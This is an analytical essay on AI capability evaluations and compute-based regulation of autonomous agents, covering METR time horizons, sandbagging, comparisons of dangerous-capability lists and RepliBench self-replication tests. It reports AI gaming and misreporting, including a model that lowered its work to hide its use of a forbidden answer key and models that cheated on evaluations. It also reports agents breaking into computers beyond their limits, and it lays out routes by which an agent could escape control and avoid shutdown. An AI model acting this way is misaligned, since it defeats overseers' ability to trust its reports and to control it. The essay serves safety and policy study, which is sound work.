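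For conventional attacks, developers write risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. One risk model in the template describes a technical non-expert who finds and exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers should test at least the risk models that require the least skill. If the AI model can't help with these, it probably can't help with harder ones. This inference can fail, because an AI model that can't turn a novice into a competent hacker might still save an expert months of routine work. Goemans and colleagues say that later versions should also cover attacks that AI makes larger or more frequent.

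The next step is to choose proxy tasks. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so a program can grade the result. To interpret a score, developers also need to know how people at different skill levels do on the same exercises with only internet search to help them. The claim being tested is that the model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.

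Finally, developers choose whether to run the model as an agent, with or without human help, or to have non-experts work through the exercises with the model's assistance. Studies with non-experts are closer to the risk model but expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than criminals. Developers also have to show that they elicited the model's abilities properly. At the most demanding level, this means improving the prompts, tools and additional training over several rounds until further effort yields little, then giving the records to independent reviewers.

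Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark low enough to allow for later improvements in tools. Suppose, for example, that apprentices score 40% on the exercises and non-experts with the model score 20%. If better tools doubled that score after release, the non-experts would match the apprentices, so a safe pass mark would have to be below 20%. To allow for a 14-fold improvement like GPT-4 Turbo's, it would have to be below 3%, and few useful models would pass.

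The template also treats every claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could give each a probability. If an argument needed six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six were true would be only 74%. A developer may also prefer exercises on which its model does badly, which is one reason the template calls for outside checks on the choice of exercises.

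### Human attackers and autonomous agents

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for misuse, where a person uses the model to do harm. Barnett and Thiergart think the three conditions are easier to meet in this case than when the model acts on its own.

| Condition | A person misuses the model | The model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive threat modelling | Perhaps possible with expert help, but hard for attackers backed by a state | Much harder, since the model may notice methods that people miss |
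| Valid proxy tasks | Perhaps possible if testers understand attacks as well as attackers do | Unclear how, since the model may not need the skills that a person would |
| Adequate elicitation | Perhaps possible if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how, since testers must get close to the model's true limit |

To assess misuse, testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers would, not find the most it can do. They have an advantage because they can use a version without safety training and train it further on hacking, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Testers may also be unable to match a hostile state, which might have a secret collection of software flaws to train the model on. Barnett and Thiergart think this matters less for models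 not much better than people, because a state could more easily carry out the attack itself. It would matter more if the model made attacks far cheaper or possible on a new scale.

A human user's skill does not limit what an autonomous agent can do. The agent could write its own tools, keep notes on what failed and combine abilities in ways the testers never tried. A misaligned agent, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would also have a reason to work harder on the task than the testers did.

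A long horizon also gives an agent more attempts. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out of its network each time it tries. If testers have it try 100 times, there is a 90% chance that every attempt will fail. If it later tries once a day for ten years and nobody notices the failures, it has about a 97% chance of getting out. The agent would therefore be unsafe even though the testers were right that it usually fails.

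### When a model passes the hardest tasks

A test can put an upper limit on even a model's measured ability only if it includes tasks the model fails. METR's 50% time horizon shows what happens when such tasks run out. It is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than humans.

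METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

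In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more. METR therefore declined to give a precise figure, and it warns on its own page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

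Only two months before, METR had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger set nearly saturated. When a model has failed few tasks, each failure has a large effect on the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Choices in the analysis also matter more when there are few failures. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for earlier models less.

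The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that success half the time is a low bar. The objection is good if the question is whether the model can replace a reliable engineer. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure the model at 80% or 95% success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours, well within the range METR's tasks cover.

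But low success rates also matter for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker can often try again. If an agent's horizon is 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, then b = 1 in the formula, which gives the following task lengths at other success rates.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a human expert |
|---|---|
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 20% | 64 hours |
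| 5% | 304 hours |

Lee puts the longest tasks in the set at about 30 hours, so the estimates in the last two rows depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve and could be far too high or too low. Testers would need projects of about seven weeks, and many attempts at each, to learn whether a model has a 5% chance of completing one.

Such tasks are expensive to build. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR would have to find someone with a free month. Later estimates of time horizons therefore rely more on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November update. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. Citing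 The Information, Faisal puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. Naam describes a separate estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models, which Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from earlier in the year, a METR employee guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026 if anyone could still measure it.

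The November update also included open-ended tasks, whose results people have to judge. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The failure shows a real weakness, but not a permanent one. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't say much about how quickly models are improving at them.

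Success on benchmark tasks may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary work. Naam examined internal records from Google and OpenAI and found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of useful work, but weaker evidence of a limit on ability, because employees giving a model routine jobs aren't trying to find out the most it can do. A malicious user could also choose the jobs that suit the model best.

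### Failing on purpose

Even a well-equipped model may fail because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. It could hide a dangerous ability by imitating a somewhat weaker model and scoring just below the pass mark, since failing every task might look odd.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of deliberately underperforming to hide an ability. Mythos Preview has since done something similar. It submitted a worse solution so that its use of a forbidden answer key wouldn't look suspicious. It was hiding a cheat rather than an ability, but it did lower the quality of its work to mislead whoever checked it.

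Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in what a model writes. Before the release of GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also exposed many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI answer a list of questions to check that nothing had made the results misleading. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, since written reasoning is incomplete and the answers come from the company whose model METR is judging.

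A stronger approach is to train the model further on tasks like those in the test. Testers could take exercises with known solutions, train the model on half of them and test it on the other half. Suppose its score rises from 20% to 70% after a few dozen examples, while a comparable model whose first score reflected its full ability rises only to 25%. The most likely explanation is that the first model already had most of the ability. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could resist such training only if its abilities had jumped suddenly, so developers should also check whether its scores fit the trend for earlier and smaller models in the same family.

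If training raises a score, testers may not know whether it uncovered a hidden ability or taught a new one. The difference often doesn't matter for judging the risk of misuse. An attacker who has the weights could do the same training, so the higher score is the relevant one.

A score that stays low is harder to interpret. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons why training might fail to bring out an ability that exists. The model may be unable to follow the method in the examples even though it has another method that works, or it may learn the examples without applying them to new tasks. Barnett and Thiergart add that people can't write examples of skills that no person has. For example, people can show a model how to exploit known software flaws, but not a type of flaw that nobody has discovered.

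Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples when a computer can check success, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. But it reinforces successful attempts, so a model that deliberately failed every time would leave nothing to reinforce. For a ten-year plan to gain power, testers would have neither examples nor a quick way to check success. Further training is therefore more useful for short, well-understood skills than for the abilities that make a long-term planning agent dangerous.

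### Claims with stated limits

A developer can still use an inability argument to support a narrow claim about a particular attacker, budget and set of tools. For example, it might claim that a person without security training, who has $10,000 and the public version of the model, can't break into a hospital's network within a month. Testers can check this by hiring such people, giving them the same resources and time, and seeing how far they get in a copy of the network. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could, in principle, support conclusions about misuse, though they think current ones fall short.

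The size of the study limits even this conclusion. If 100 people try and none succeeds, the 3/n rule still allows for a success rate of up to 3%, or 300 successful break-ins among 10,000 similar people. The developer could strengthen the result by using partial scores to show that nobody came close.

A claim that a model can't do a task with today's tools also goes out of date. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% without any change to the model, so a developer would have to repeat its tests as tools improve and withdraw the model if the claim stopped being true. A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, so it would have to allow for future tools before release.

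A developer could limit a claim about an autonomous agent in the same way, by saying that the agent can't escape from a particular computer within a week without internet access. These limits are safeguards, so Goemans and colleagues would call this a control argument, which depends on the safeguards continuing to work, rather than an inability argument. A company that wants an agent to run a business for ten years can't impose these limits, and would have to show that the agent is harmless with money, staff and an internet connection.

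In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Development of a high-risk system would stop if the tests revealed too much danger or if the experts found the justification inadequate. A developer might convince the experts that a novice can't misuse its model. But for a capable long-term planning agent, the developer would have to justify assuming that its testers had come close to the agent's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way to do that at present. The lack of a justification would be enough to stop the project, even if the agent had failed every dangerous task.

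## Listing the dangerous capabilities

Before a regulator can apply the limit on resources that Cohen and colleagues propose, someone has to list the dangerous capabilities, above all those that would let an agent escape human control. The list has to cover the routes to disaster, or a developer could lawfully build an agent that was dangerous in a way nobody had written down. The entries also have to be distinct. If "hacking" and "autonomy" overlap, two teams may record the same break-in under different headings, and nobody can compare their estimates of the resources needed to produce each capability. Each entry must state how strong the capability has to be to count as dangerous, since almost any chatbot can write a persuasive letter. Testers must also be able to measure whether a system has reached that level. Even a regulator who never tests the new agent has to know which earlier systems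 had the capability and what resources went into building them.

A list limited to capabilities that can be measured can leave out dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the capabilities that the company tracks most closely. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm. The harm must be severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. Finally, OpenAI must be able to build tests that closely track the danger. An ability that nobody knows how to test fails this last condition, however dangerous it is. OpenAI puts such abilities among its "research categories", which it studies without setting capability levels for them. One of them is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, which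 is close to what Cohen's rule covers.

### Seven lists compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, and governments have written their own lists. The table below compares the list by Shevlane and colleagues with three government texts and three developers' frameworks. The government texts are President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025; the 2025 Code of Practice that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act; and SB 53, a California law of 2025. Coverage under all three depends partly on a model's training compute. The developers' frameworks are OpenAI's from 2025, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach; the April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026); and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

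| List | Main entries | No main entry for | Escape from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | Hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is under test), self-proliferation | General skills such as browsing the internet | In detail: breaking out, earning money, renting computers, running many other AI systems |
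| US executive order | Helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, powerful automated hacking, evading human control | Persuasion, AI research | Only by deception or concealment |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control | AI research | One of the four main risks |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, evading control | Persuasion, AI research | Counts if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
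| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Persuasion, nuclear weapons | Research categories only |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research, stealth with situational awareness | Self-copying, long-term planning | A lower-tier level for stealth and situational awareness |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Hacking, persuasion, self-copying | Sabotage by systems that people already rely on |

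Every list includes biological and chemical weapons, and all but Anthropic's have an entry for hacking. Only Shevlane and colleagues give long-horizon planning a main entry, although the EU Code names it among the capabilities that can contribute to its four risks. Shevlane and colleagues also come closest to describing an escape step by step. But they set no capability levels, so their list doesn't distinguish a model that finds an occasional software flaw from one that could disable a power grid.

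The developers' lists do set levels. The higher of OpenAI's two levels for hacking, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, may do so. Even this detailed definition leaves room for judgement, since people can disagree about how many systems are "many" and which are well defended.

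The developers' lists cover escape from control least thoroughly. OpenAI used to track "model autonomy", which included autonomous replication. In 2025 it split this category, kept tracking AI self-improvement and moved the rest to research because it considered those threat models immature. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, describes a similar change of mind. Some early policies mentioned autonomous replication, but Painter came to worry more about AI that automates AI research. Once a system can do that, nobody can put a limit on how fast its other abilities will grow, so other threats become hard to rule out.

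This is a good reason to include AI research on the list, but not a good reason to omit escape. If the list covered only AI research, an agent that could escape and keep itself running, but couldn't improve AI, would count as safe.

The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks were a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. Shevlane and colleagues included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The seven lists may therefore largely reflect the judgement of one fairly small group. Karnofsky (2024) noted in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the companies had given little explanation of how they set their levels. The lists are also unstable. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

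### Abilities, outcomes and tripwires

Some entries in the table, such as hacking, are abilities, while others, such as loss of control, are outcomes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it meets the new laws, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's controls, and one that does something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

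Listing an outcome, such as loss of control, covers every way an agent could cause it, even ways nobody has imagined. But testers can't check for loss of control without risking it, and regulators can't tell from the outcome alone what resources an agent would need to cause it. Abilities are easier to test and to match with resources, but a list of them may be incomplete.

Karnofsky uses "tripwire capabilities" to tie abilities to outcomes. A tripwire is an ability chosen in advance, and a developer whose model has it must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Karnofsky looked for abilities that might appear fairly soon, that fit a plausible account of how harm would occur, and that call for safeguards too difficult to add at the last minute. Each ability also had to carry a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion,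 and be described precisely enough to guide the design of a test.

One of the six tripwires is an AI that can advise someone on chemical or biological weapons as well as a human expert. With the AI's help, a person with a college education, a moderate amount of time and money, and no relevant expertise would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This description specifies the actor, the kind of help and the outcome, which few entries in the table do. The other five concern state weapons programmes, state hacking, the discovery of software flaws, professional persuasion and AI research.

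Each tripwire comes with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For the weapons adviser, the test might have an amateur use the AI to attempt a harmless laboratory task of the same difficulty. A model that passed might still fall short in the real world, but no remaining practical test could show this. Karnofsky would therefore assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

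None of the six tripwires covers escape from control. Karnofsky lists planning, coordination and evasion of oversight only as further possibilities, and considers rogue AI mainly as a consequence of extreme persuasion or fast AI research. The sketch is also mostly limited to abilities that some humans already have, which makes the tests easier to design but leaves out much of what only a machine could do. Karnofsky recommends a formal exercise to list and rank all plausible threats.

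Whether an ability is dangerous also depends on who has it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder. The outcome becomes feasible once the actor can reach the gate, whose height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. A state already has many rungs, such as laboratories, money and trained staff, while a lone novice has few. AI adds rungs by supplying information, code or help with failed experiments. The same model might therefore enable a state programme to achieve an outcome that a novice still couldn't.

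Two studies that CSIS cites show the difference between helping someone with one step of a dangerous task and enabling them to complete it. In one, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a task with several stages.

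The ladder also applies to a long-term planning agent acting on its own. An agent that runs a business starts with a bank account and with employees and suppliers who follow its instructions, so it needs fewer abilities of its own than an isolated agent does. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI takes this into account. It covers systems with only moderate skill at autonomous action and subterfuge if people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. A regulator who decides before the agent exists can't know what access it will have later, and would have to assume wide access or make restricted access a condition of the licence.

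### Breaking one capability into parts

"Escape from human control" is too broad to test as a single capability, so researchers divide it up. The UK AI Security Institute built the RepliBench tests to measure whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes four parts of this ability: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computers, copying the model onto them and keeping access to them. In the tests, a model may have to pass a financial service's identity checks, for example, or buy computing time from a cloud provider.

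The report gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at the early steps of getting money and computers, but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents could do on the same tasks. But the tasks are simplified, and the UK AI Security Institute points out that a real agent would have to do several of them in sequence without anyone noticing.

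An agent's average success rate across the four parts can be misleading. Suppose one agent succeeds at each part 60% of the time, independently. Its average is 60%, and it completes the whole sequence in 0.6^4, or about 13%, of attempts. Another agent always succeeds at three parts and never at the fourth. Its average is higher, at 75%, but it can't complete the sequence unless somebody does the fourth part for it. A useful list would therefore need a level for each part as well as one for the total.

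RepliBench is also based on one idea of how an agent would escape. An open model could skip the step of obtaining its weights, because anyone can download them. An agent could break into computers instead of paying for them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. And an agent that a company depends on might avoid shutdown without copying itself.

### Why routes outnumber entries

These alternatives multiply quickly. Suppose an agent can escape permanently only if it gets a copy of itself out, finds computers to run the copy on, and avoids shutdown there. Suppose also that there are four ways to do each of these, and that the people writing the list think of three of the four ways to do each.

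| Function | Ways on the list | Way that nobody listed |
|---|---|---|
| Get a copy out | Exploit a flaw in the network; talk an employee into helping; misuse the access it has for its work | Train a smaller successor elsewhere |
| Find computers | Rent them; break into them; share those of another AI system | Win customers who run the copy themselves |
| Avoid shutdown | Hide; spread to many places; threaten retaliation | Become too useful to switch off |

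If an outcome needs three functions and each can be performed in four ways, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes to it. A list with three of the four ways for each function contains only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of those routes, or 42%. The share falls as the number of functions grows. If an outcome needed ten functions, a list with three-quarters of the ways for each would contain less than 6% of the routes.

The easiest route matters most for Cohen's rule because it takes the fewest resources. If ways are missing from the list at random, the chance that it contains the easiest way to perform each of the three functions is also 27/64. More than half the time, the regulator would miss at least one of these easiest ways and might set the resource limit too high.

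The list of dangerous capabilities is probably skewed toward what is easy for people, since people tend to think of that first. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that no method predicts when a model will become able to use a route its evaluators never considered.

Even a complete list of capabilities would not identify which combinations are dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest cases to involve several capabilities at once, and call for research into which combinations are worst. Their nine capabilities form 36 pairs and 502 combinations of two or more. If each capability has three levels, there are 19,683 possible profiles. A moderately good hacker that can plan for months may be more dangerous than a brilliant hacker that loses track of its aim within an hour, but separate limits for each capability might flag only the second. OpenAI gives the example of a model with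 both advanced hacking skill and long-range autonomy, which could get past sandboxes and monitoring and so compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks.

Shevlane and colleagues also mention that an agent can sometimes get an ability it lacks from a user, hired workers or other AI systems. For example, an agent that fails an identity check could pay a person to pass it. OpenAI's agents posted their findings on their message board, so one agent could use what another had worked out. Tests of a single agent without money or helpers would miss these workarounds.

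The list would need revision even if AI stopped improving, because defences change. Karnofsky argues that some abilities don't belong on a list of tripwires, and gives fraud as an example. Banks would probably respond to early losses with better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the damage grew too large. Skill at finding software flaws also helps defenders as well as attackers. CSIS cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. The danger from an unchanged model can also grow, for example if companies that make DNA to order stopped screening their customers.

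Researching the list is itself risky, because a thorough catalogue of routes to harm would also help criminals. Barnett and Thiergart recommend that developers publish their assumptions only where this is safe. A regulator might likewise have to keep part of its list secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to spot the gaps.

### An ability that every route needs

The gaps would not matter if every route depended on the same ability. A regulator could then clear an agent by showing that it lacked that ability, without knowing every route.

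Google DeepMind reasons in much this way. It analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines its critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause such harm. A model below all the levels counts as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to those harms. Karnofsky uses the same logic to make testing less demanding. A team can replace the full limit eval with any test that it can argue a model must be able to pass in order to pass the full eval.

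In the example with 64 routes, every route requires the agent to find computers. If testers showed that the agent could not use any of the four ways to find them, they would rule out all 64 routes with four tests. But if they knew of only three ways and ruled those out, 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 routes would remain open, all using the way they had missed. The regulator no longer needs a complete list of ways to perform every function, but it still needs one for the function it relies on.

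The claim that every route needs this ability covers all routes, including those nobody has thought of. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a single unanticipated route is enough to make it false, and an autonomous system might find one.

Some harms require a specific physical resource. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, and CSIS notes that AI can explain how to enrich uranium but can't supply any. However, fissile material is a resource that governments can guard, not an ability of the agent. The nearest equivalent for escape is computing hardware, which any AI system needs to run. But suitable computers are far more common than enriched uranium, and an agent able to build a smaller successor could manage with fewer of them.

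Stealth looks like a good candidate for a list of dangerous capabilities, because people can try to stop an agent they have noticed. Google DeepMind sets its level for stealth and situational awareness at the point where it can no longer rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control. But the agents in the 2026 incidents needed little stealth, because nobody was watching them closely. How much stealth an escape requires therefore depends on how well the agent is monitored, and monitoring can change after a regulator has approved the agent.

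Long-term planning also seems hard to do without, at least for a slow and complicated takeover. But a competent long-term planning agent has this ability by design, so showing that the agent lacked it would mean showing that the agent didn't work.

Basic abilities, such as operating a computer without help, are almost certainly necessary for escape, but any useful agent has them. An agent may well lack a specialised ability, such as finding new software flaws, but it can often take another route or buy a substitute. To clear a useful agent, a regulator would need to identify an ability that is necessary for escape but not for ordinary work. Nobody has yet identified one, and if somebody did, testers would still have to prove that the agent lacks it.

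Cohen's rule could use a necessary ability without such a proof. The regulator would estimate the resources at which the ability first appears and set the limit below that point. If the ability is necessary, the limit is safe whatever routes the list has missed. A more basic ability is more certain to be necessary, but a limit based on it also blocks more harmless agents. Cohen accepts blocking some harmless agents, but the rule could block a great many, because the agents of 2026 already write software, use the internet and complete tasks that would take a person a day. A limit based on abilities as basic as these would rule out any long-term planning agent built with the resources behind today's commercial systems.

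## Estimating the resources a dangerous capability needs

A regulator who makes a decision about an agent before it exists can't observe its capabilities, but can ask which chips the developer plans to train it on, for how long, with what data and by what method. Caputo (2025) explains why this information was useful while developers improved models mainly by making them larger. Larger models needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments could track who was building them. Capability also rose fairly predictably with scale, so regulators could roughly predict what the next model would do from its inputs.

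Training compute is the easiest of these inputs to express as a number. Osogami gives a common rule of thumb: a language model with N weights, trained on D tokens of text, takes about 6 × N × D operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it took about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

A developer chooses both N and D before the run begins, so a regulator could have this figure in advance.

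It is much harder to say how much compute a given capability needs. When the Center for AI Policy asked Cohen about a limit in 2024, Cohen first said 10 to the "20 something" operations, then "maybe 10 to the 30 something". Read literally, that is a range from 10^20 to 10^39. The remark was offhand, and Cohen called the measure crude, but the width of the range matters because a limit near the bottom would stop projects that a university could afford, while one near the top would stop nothing that anyone could build.

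Cohen wanted the limit set at the point where nobody can rule out that an agent could escape human control. The regulator therefore needs to estimate the smallest amount of resources that could plausibly be enough, which may be far below the best guess. That amount also depends on the training method, which is why Cohen would exempt systems trained only to imitate. The regulator would need a separate estimate for each dangerous capability on the list and each method that could produce it.

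### Effective compute

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers allow for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency.

Efficiency is set to 1 at some starting date. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations with today's methods, and efficiency grows sixfold a year. After two years efficiency is 6 × 6 = 36, so the same capability takes

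10^26 / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 1.25 × 10^22 useful operations in a year of training. The first run would occupy roughly 8,000 chips for a year, and the second about 220. If the limit stayed at 10^26 operations, a developer could by then legally train an agent with 36 times the effective compute at which the capability appears.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first put models on a common scale, although few models have taken the same tests. Their statistical model assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

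C = k × log F + b.

Here k is how much a given increase in compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, an average of 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

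The weak point is k, which is estimated from three families of Llama models with four models in each. The second family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, and the third gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues doubted the third family's result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from a factor of 1 (no gain) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was 9.

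| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | never |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 50 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues also assumed that efficiency grows equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. If it grows faster for large training runs, which they consider possible, the resources needed for the most advanced agents would fall faster than the average rate they estimated.

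A LessWrong essay, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a much higher rate. A commenter objected that its result came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so other developers could match those models with much less compute. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure the progress of the best methods, but it should not reassure a regulator, because the first model to show a dangerous capability may also have been trained inefficiently. A limit based on that model's compute would then be too high from the start.

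Freezing training compute would not stop capability from rising either. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises by about 0.3 a year at fixed compute, and that the score predicts METR's time horizon fairly well. By these estimates, a developer that stayed at a legal compute limit could still roughly triple its models' time horizon every year.

Progress may have sped up since then. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate measures capability, and some of the improvement may come from more compute. But if efficiency also grew at twice the old pace, it would rise sixfold every six months, and a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need fewer than 10^23 two years later.

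### What else changes the requirement

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable after it has learned to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A law that counts all training includes the compute spent on reinforcement learning. But an estimate based on older models, which had little reinforcement learning, will overstate the resources a new agent needs.

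According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. This makes Cohen's exemption for imitators hard to police. If a developer turned a 10^26-operation imitator into an agent with another 1%, the total would still round to 10^26, and the change would show only in records of the training method.

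Tools can raise a model's ability without further training, as when new scaffolding took GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 71% on a hacking test. Developers can also train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, which gives the small model abilities it wouldn't get from its own training compute alone. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

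ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The difference comes partly from distillation, but also from using methods that American companies have already shown to work, buying training tasks and stealing secrets. To account for distillation, a regulator could count the stronger model's compute toward the smaller model's total, but would have to know where the training data came from.

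*Beyond Training* (2026) cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could build a leading model while staying under a compute threshold. The developer could fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an already trained model, or use unusually large amounts of compute when running the finished model.

### Compute spent while running

An agent that reasons through a problem step by step, or tries many plans and keeps the best, uses compute each time it runs. This is called inference compute, and it can be very large. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a copy of Llama 3.1 405B writing 100 tokens a second would use about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in a year. Ten thousand copies would use 2.6 × 10^25, around 70% of what it took to train the model. *Beyond Training* found that none of the existing rules it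 examined attaches any obligation to inference compute.

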